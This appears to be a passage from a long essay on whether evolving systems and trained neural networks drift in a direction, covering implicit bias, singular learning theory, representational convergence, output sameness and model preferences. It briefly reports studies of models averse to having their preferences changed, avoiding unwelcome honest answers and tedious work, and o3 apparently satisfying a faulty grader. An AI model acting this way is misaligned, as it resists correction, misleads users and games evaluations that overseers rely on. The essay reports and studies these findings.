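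Others doubt that anyone can test the law. The astrobiologist Sara Walker, who helped develop a rival theory of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that she didn't see what an experiment would look for or how anyone would control it. Hazen conceded that functional information is impossible to calculate for most physical objects, even a single cell. He compared this to the asteroid belt, whose motions can't be calculated exactly but can be approximated well enough to steer a spacecraft through it. But astronomers can check their approximations against the asteroids' observed positions, while nobody has an independent measurement of a cell's functional information.

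Hazen and Wong made their case to a wider public in the book *Time's Second Arrow* in February 2026. Wang (2026), in *宇宙究竟在走向有序还是无序？* ("Is the universe heading for order or disorder?"), describes the reaction. Graham Shields, reviewing the book in *Nature*, found it stimulating but far from conclusive, and asked whether local order needs a law of its own or is just an eddy in the general rise of entropy. The researcher Hector Zenil argued that the law is redundant, because the theory of computation already predicts that simple, modular structures will appear more often than others.

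Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, they keep the idea of selection for function but give up the claim that it is a new law. They think it is useful for describing tumours, communities of microbes and the chemistry that preceded life, where it is hard to say what counts as a parent or an offspring. They stress that it adds no new evolutionary process. They also warn that improvements may not accumulate in things that merely last, without growing or reproducing, and that the idea doesn't suit one-off systems such as the whole biosphere. This narrower position is sensible, but it keeps little of the claim that all evolving systems share a direction.

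Wong and his co-authors make one prediction that a spacecraft could check. Sunlight breaks up methane in the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and releases hydrogen. They suggest that another product, acetylene, may form graphene on the surface. Graphene holds hydrogen well, and the stored hydrogen could help rebuild methane and keep the cycle going. NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that will sample Titan's surface, may be able to check for graphene.

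Finding it would be impressive, though ordinary chemistry might also explain it. If Dragonfly finds only simpler compounds, supporters could still say that Titan's chemistry was under selection for something other than storing hydrogen. The mission would be a real test only if they committed to hydrogen storage as the function before the results came in.

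## What training pushes large neural networks towards

Nobody has found a quantity that rises in every evolving system, but neural networks are a narrower case. Engineers choose the loss that training lowers, and they can repeat the process and inspect every parameter. But the loss alone doesn't determine what kind of network they will get, because a large network has a vast number of parameter settings with equally low loss. A training method's tendency to favour some of these settings over others is its *implicit bias*.

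The choice can matter when the network gets a new kind of input. In the spam filter, for example, the two words that always appeared together ended up with weights of 1.5 each when both weights started at 0, but 2.5 and 0.5 when they started at 2 and 0. The two filters agree on every training message, but a new message that contains only the first word scores 1.5 in one and 2.5 in the other. Starting from zero leads to the solution with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares (4.5, against 6.5 for the other), even though the loss doesn't reward small weights.

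### Two weights and one right answer

An even smaller network shows how noise can take over the choice. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output is the input itself. For an input of 1, the loss is

L = (ab − 1)².

Every point with ab = 1 is perfect, including a = b = 1 and the pair a = 2, b = 0.5. With infinitely small steps and no noise, the weights move at the rates da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a. The rate of change of a² − b² is then

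2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt) = −4(ab − 1)ab + 4(ab − 1)ab = 0.

So a² − b² never changes, and the starting point decides where training ends:

| Start (a, b) | a² − b² throughout | End (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 4 | 2.06, 0.49 |
| 0.1, 0 | 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0, 3 | −9 | 0.33, 3.02 |

Now suppose noise makes each step's label either 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low at random. An ordinary step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²r², where r is the error on that step. Without noise, r shrinks to zero and the difference stops changing. With noise, r never settles at zero, so the difference keeps shrinking. If η is 0.1, it shrinks by at least 1 per cent a step on average. A network that starts at a = 2, b = 0.5 has a difference of 3.75, which should fall below 0.03 within 500 steps. The pair moves along the curve of perfect solutions until a and b are nearly equal.

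*Weight decay*, a term commonly added to the loss to penalise large weights, has the same effect here. Adding γ(a² + b²) makes the difference shrink at the rate 4γ, although it also pulls ab slightly below 1.

Among the perfect solutions, a = b = 1 is also the *flattest* minimum, meaning that the loss curves least there. The usual measure of curvature is the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, which adds up the curvature in each direction. For perfect solutions it equals 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at a = b = 1 and 8.5 at a = 2, b = 0.5. Randomly nudging both weights by about 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.02 at the first point and 0.04 at the second.

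The two points in this example differ in flatness, but both multiply every input by 1, so they give identical outputs on all data, including new data. This is a reason for caution about the claim, which researchers often suggest, that flat minima do better on new data. Flatness can only help where it comes with a difference in the network's outputs.

### Noise as a force

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, extend this reasoning to larger networks. They show that training in finite steps on random batches behaves approximately like smooth, noiseless training on a different loss:

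L + γ|θ|² + (η/4) × (average of |g|²).

Here θ is all the parameters and g is the list of slopes from one random batch. The last term penalises settings where the slopes are large or vary a lot from batch to batch. In the two-weight example with labels that are wrong by ±0.5, this term equals 0.025(a² + b²) along the curve of perfect solutions, so the noise acts just like weight decay.

Ziyin and co-authors call the resulting push an *entropic force*. The name comes from physics, where a stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have more ways to be crumpled than straight. They conclude that conserved quantities such as a² − b² are a poor guide to real training, because they stay constant only when the training steps are infinitely small.

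In larger networks, noise and weight decay no longer push in the same direction. Weight decay evens out the size of the weights in different layers, whereas noise evens out the size of the slopes. When training uses both, the network ends up somewhere in between.

Noise doesn't always lead to flat minima. Ziyin and colleagues showed that a two-layer network with no non-linear steps reaches the flattest solution if the labels for every output are equally noisy. If there are two outputs and one has 100 times the noise variance of the other, their formula gives a solution about 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest. They suspect this matters for language models, because some words are easy to predict from what comes before and others are not. Their proofs require exact symmetries, such as being able to double one weight and halve another without changing the network's output, but their experiments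 on networks without such symmetries showed similar tendencies.

### When the worse solution wins

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* gives another reason why learning may not favour the parameter settings with the lowest loss. The theory describes *Bayesian learning*, which spreads probability over all possible settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. A region of settings can gain probability by fitting well, or by containing a great many settings that fit almost as well as its best one.

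For n training examples, the theory scores each region by

nL + λ log n,

where L is the region's lowest average loss per example, log is the natural logarithm and λ is the *learning coefficient*. The region with the lowest score gets most of the probability. λ measures how quickly the supply of good settings runs out as we ask for a loss closer to the best. In the two-weight network, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If only one point were perfect, the good settings would typically form a patch with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. A lower λ means a simpler solution in the sense that fewer things have to be exactly right.

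Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10:

| Training examples | Better fit (0.10n + 50 log n) | Simpler (0.11n + 10 log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 1,192 |
| 43,000 | 4,833 | 4,837 |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 11,115 |

The simpler, worse solution is more probable until there are about 43,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on the scores. Ignoring smaller terms, the simpler region is still over 300 times as probable at 42,000 examples, but the more complicated region is over 200,000 times as probable at 44,000. More data therefore pushes a Bayesian learner towards more complicated solutions, sometimes in sudden jumps.

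Unlike Bayesian learning, gradient descent follows a single path, and it may stay in the simpler region long after 43,000 examples because no downhill route leads out. Taking more training steps is also different from having more examples. λ is different from flatness too. It is ½ at every perfect point of the two-weight network, so it gives no reason to prefer a = b.

The theory is still a useful source of hypotheses. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues reported in 2024 that small transformers, the type of network behind language models, develop in distinct stages. In many of these stages the loss fell while an estimate of λ rose, as the theory suggests, but in some the estimate fell. So gradient descent doesn't always move from simpler to more complicated solutions.

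### Whether networks become alike inside

If implicit bias is strong enough, separate networks might end up alike whatever their starting points. A network turns each input into lists of numbers, called *representations*, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models grow, the distances between their representations of the same things become more similar from one model to another. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that physical things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

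Their main test compared a vision model with a language model as follows:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each picture, find the 10 others that the vision model places nearest to it.
3. For its caption, find the 10 other captions that the language model places nearest.
4. Work out what share of the two sets of neighbours match.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how much vision and language models agree on which items are most alike. One pair scored 0.135, compared with about 0.01 for two unrelated models, but only 0.008 when each model could choose neighbours from 15 million pictures or captions. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because nothing is closer. In a huge one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption naming the same make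 of car. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept agreeing in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that recent, stronger language models no longer match vision models much better than their predecessors did.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that part of the fall comes from the test itself. The 10 nearest of 15 million pictures are far closer together than the 10 nearest of 1,024, so matching them is harder. When Koepke's team set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. That result fits both accounts. But a shared model of reality ought to include the details, so the fall still counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis.

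Other similarity scores compare the whole arrangement of inputs, not only near neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates these scores in two ways. Wider networks use longer lists of numbers, which produce more resemblance by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 40-layer model and a 24-layer model offer 960 pairs, so the best match is likely to score high even if the models are unrelated. The team measured the effect of chance by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions, then corrected for it. Most of the growth in whole-arrangement similarity disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

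Shi's team thinks this correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), and the team could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When the team compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its original sign. It is therefore still unclear whether large models are converging in their overall arrangement, although their agreement on coarse neighbourhoods is much better established.

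### Shared data or shared training

Networks could become alike because they learn from the same data, because their training methods favour the same solutions, or because the world has a structure that any good model has to capture. For example, if two email companies trained spam filters on entirely separate mail and still got similar filters, shared data couldn't be the reason.

Controlled experiments on small models show that training data affects how alike two models become. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied how much training data two models shared while keeping the amount of data, the task and the type of network the same. More overlap generally made the models more alike. So did more similar tasks, and combining the two had the most consistent effect. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that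 two models become more alike when both train on more data, and attributes this to less noise in their representations.

Training alone can, in theory, also produce convergence. Ziyin and colleagues proved that two deep networks without non-linear steps will end up with the same representations, apart from rotation and scale, if noise determines which of the perfect solutions they reach. This holds even if each network receives inputs scrambled in a different but reversible way. Almost all of the perfect solutions lack this similarity, so low loss can't explain it. The guarantee disappears if a tiny amount of weight decay determines the solution instead of noise. The proof may therefore not apply to real networks, which are non-linear and usually trained with weight decay.

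At the scale of today's largest models, nobody can fully separate these causes. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) accepts that such models can't have completely independent training data, and describes how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question. It notes that vision and language models resemble each other even though one learns from pictures and the other from text. This is some evidence that the world plays a role, but people choose which pictures to take and which captions to write, so both kinds of data also reflect human interests.

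### Whether models give the same answers

Language models also produce similar writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the time-metaphor exercise with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, behind sculptors and pickpockets; some answers offered several metaphors. The original team supplied responses from 43 models, in which rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The answers had one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters. Of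 the 12 topics tested, time produced some of the least varied answers.

Their more important objection is that the 2025 study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline for judging how similar answers to the same request were. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score highly for similarity even when their ideas differ. The study counted two answers as similar if their score passed a threshold such as 0.8, but Schaeffer's team found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs expressing different ideas also passed 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the study didn't compare models with people. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did so in 2025, and found that models' creative answers were much more alike than people's.

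Developers often blame fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, when models keep returning to the same answers. Fortier, Chen and West tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) by fine-tuning a base model, which had only learned to predict text. After training on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on other subjects, the model developed favourite metaphors for most of the topics tested. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and chose a river 48 per cent of the time. Adding one example of each topic's existing favourite raised the favourites' shares to between 48 and 92 per cent.

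Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify sameness but not introduce it. The claim that it can't introduce sameness is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich example did change the model's habit. But their experiment is good evidence that the preference for rivers existed before fine-tuning. That preference may come from the pretraining text, though they found that how often a metaphor appears there doesn't by itself predict whether a model will favour it.

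Fine-tuning also reduces the variety of a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the Olmo 3 model through each stage. Versions trained to reason at length lost more variety when they learned from a narrow set of worked examples, while versions trained to follow instructions lost more when they learned from ranked answers. So there is probably no single stage at which models become alike. Schaeffer's team found that changing only the prompt made answers more varied, so the models can still produce the rarer metaphors.

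### Whether preferences become more consistent

Models might also converge in what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models with 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. Their method was as follows:

1. Show the model two outcomes and make it choose one.
2. Repeat the question with the order reversed and the wording changed, to get a probability for each choice.
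3. Give each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and adjust these until they predict the choices as well as possible.

The predicted probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where μ is an option's average, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x's average is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

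More capable models had more consistent preferences. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse) in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of triples were circular. In free-form answers, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. No developer would have asked for some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

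Larger models' utilities were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from overlapping training data. Larger models were more averse than smaller ones to futures in which their preferences had changed, although the team didn't find them resisting such changes.

All this depends on what models say they would choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first reproduced the earlier result, with utilities that predicted 94 per cent of new choices by seven models. They then asked the same models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the results without knowing what had been promised:

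| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no promised outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could do better work, since they did so in response to the plea. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they weren't ignoring the promise altogether, because the harmful outcomes made their work worse. The rankings are real regularities in how models answer questions, but they don't seem to work as incentives.

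In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do, or at least start, the ones they picked. When offered a longer and a shorter version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work. The difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

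More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67). Some of that correlation came from weak models that tend to pick whichever option comes first. Without the models that did this most, it weakened to −0.60 for questions, and for professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model that always picks the first option is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but a model can stop favouring the first option without acquiring a more coherent set of goals.

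Choices with consequences may still be the better guide to what models prefer. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty described their later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

### Whether mistakes become more systematic

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed almost the opposite trend, that more intelligent systems may generally be less coherent. Human beings are intelligent and still "a hot mess" of conflicting aims, whereas people who fear that a very capable AI will pursue the wrong goal assume that it will pursue that goal consistently.

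With other researchers, he later tested the idea on models' mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's *incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0.

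In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held among repeated attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones.

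Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second effect was less clear. The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias and variance both fell as the transformers got larger, but bias fell faster, which means that their ability to identify the right target improved faster with size than their ability to pursue it consistently.

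Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that the share of a model's error due to variance reveals little about its goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it was hardly ever wrong, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the nearly error-free model would be much better to have, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

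A simple case supports the critic. If a question has two possible answers and a model gets it right with probability p, then under squared error the bias² is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. A model that improves from 60 to 90 per cent becomes more incoherent by this measure, even though it makes the same mistake every time it fails. This effect can't explain the finding about longer reasoning, since accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer, but it does make comparisons between models of different ability hard to interpret.

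The larger limitation is that every main task had a known right answer and an objective that Hägele and his co-authors considered well chosen. They say they would expect the error from a badly chosen objective to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a system that has learned to satisfy a faulty grader, as late versions of o3 seem to have done.

*Utility Engineering* suggests that more capable models rank outcomes more consistently, while *The Hot Mess of AI* finds that their mistakes on long tasks remain erratic. Both findings can be true because the papers measure different things. A chess player, for example, can always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and still blunder differently in every game.

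### Directions without aims

With label noise, the weights' movement towards a = b is plastic and persistent, but so is a marble's roll to the bottom of a bowl. Balanced weights are more like the granite pebbles on the beach than like a heart, because balancing them doesn't change what the network does, and they stay balanced because noise disturbs them least there.

Convergence isn't a purpose either, because training doesn't keep a feature for resembling one in another network. If two networks develop similar features because those features lower the loss, each feature may still have a function on the selection view, as the lenses of octopuses and vertebrates do.

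Consistent preferences are a better candidate, particularly on the observer view. A table of utilities that predicts 94 per cent of a model's new choices describes those choices usefully. But the model may not be trying to bring about the top-ranked outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that it mostly isn't.

The dislike of tedious work comes closer to an inner goal, because models act on it when given a choice. But this might only be a habit of picking the shorter list. Researchers could test this by removing the shorter list and leaving the model another way to avoid the work, such as writing a program to do it or handing it to another model. If the model avoided dull tasks in these ways but not equally long creative ones, avoiding tedium would look more like an inner goal.
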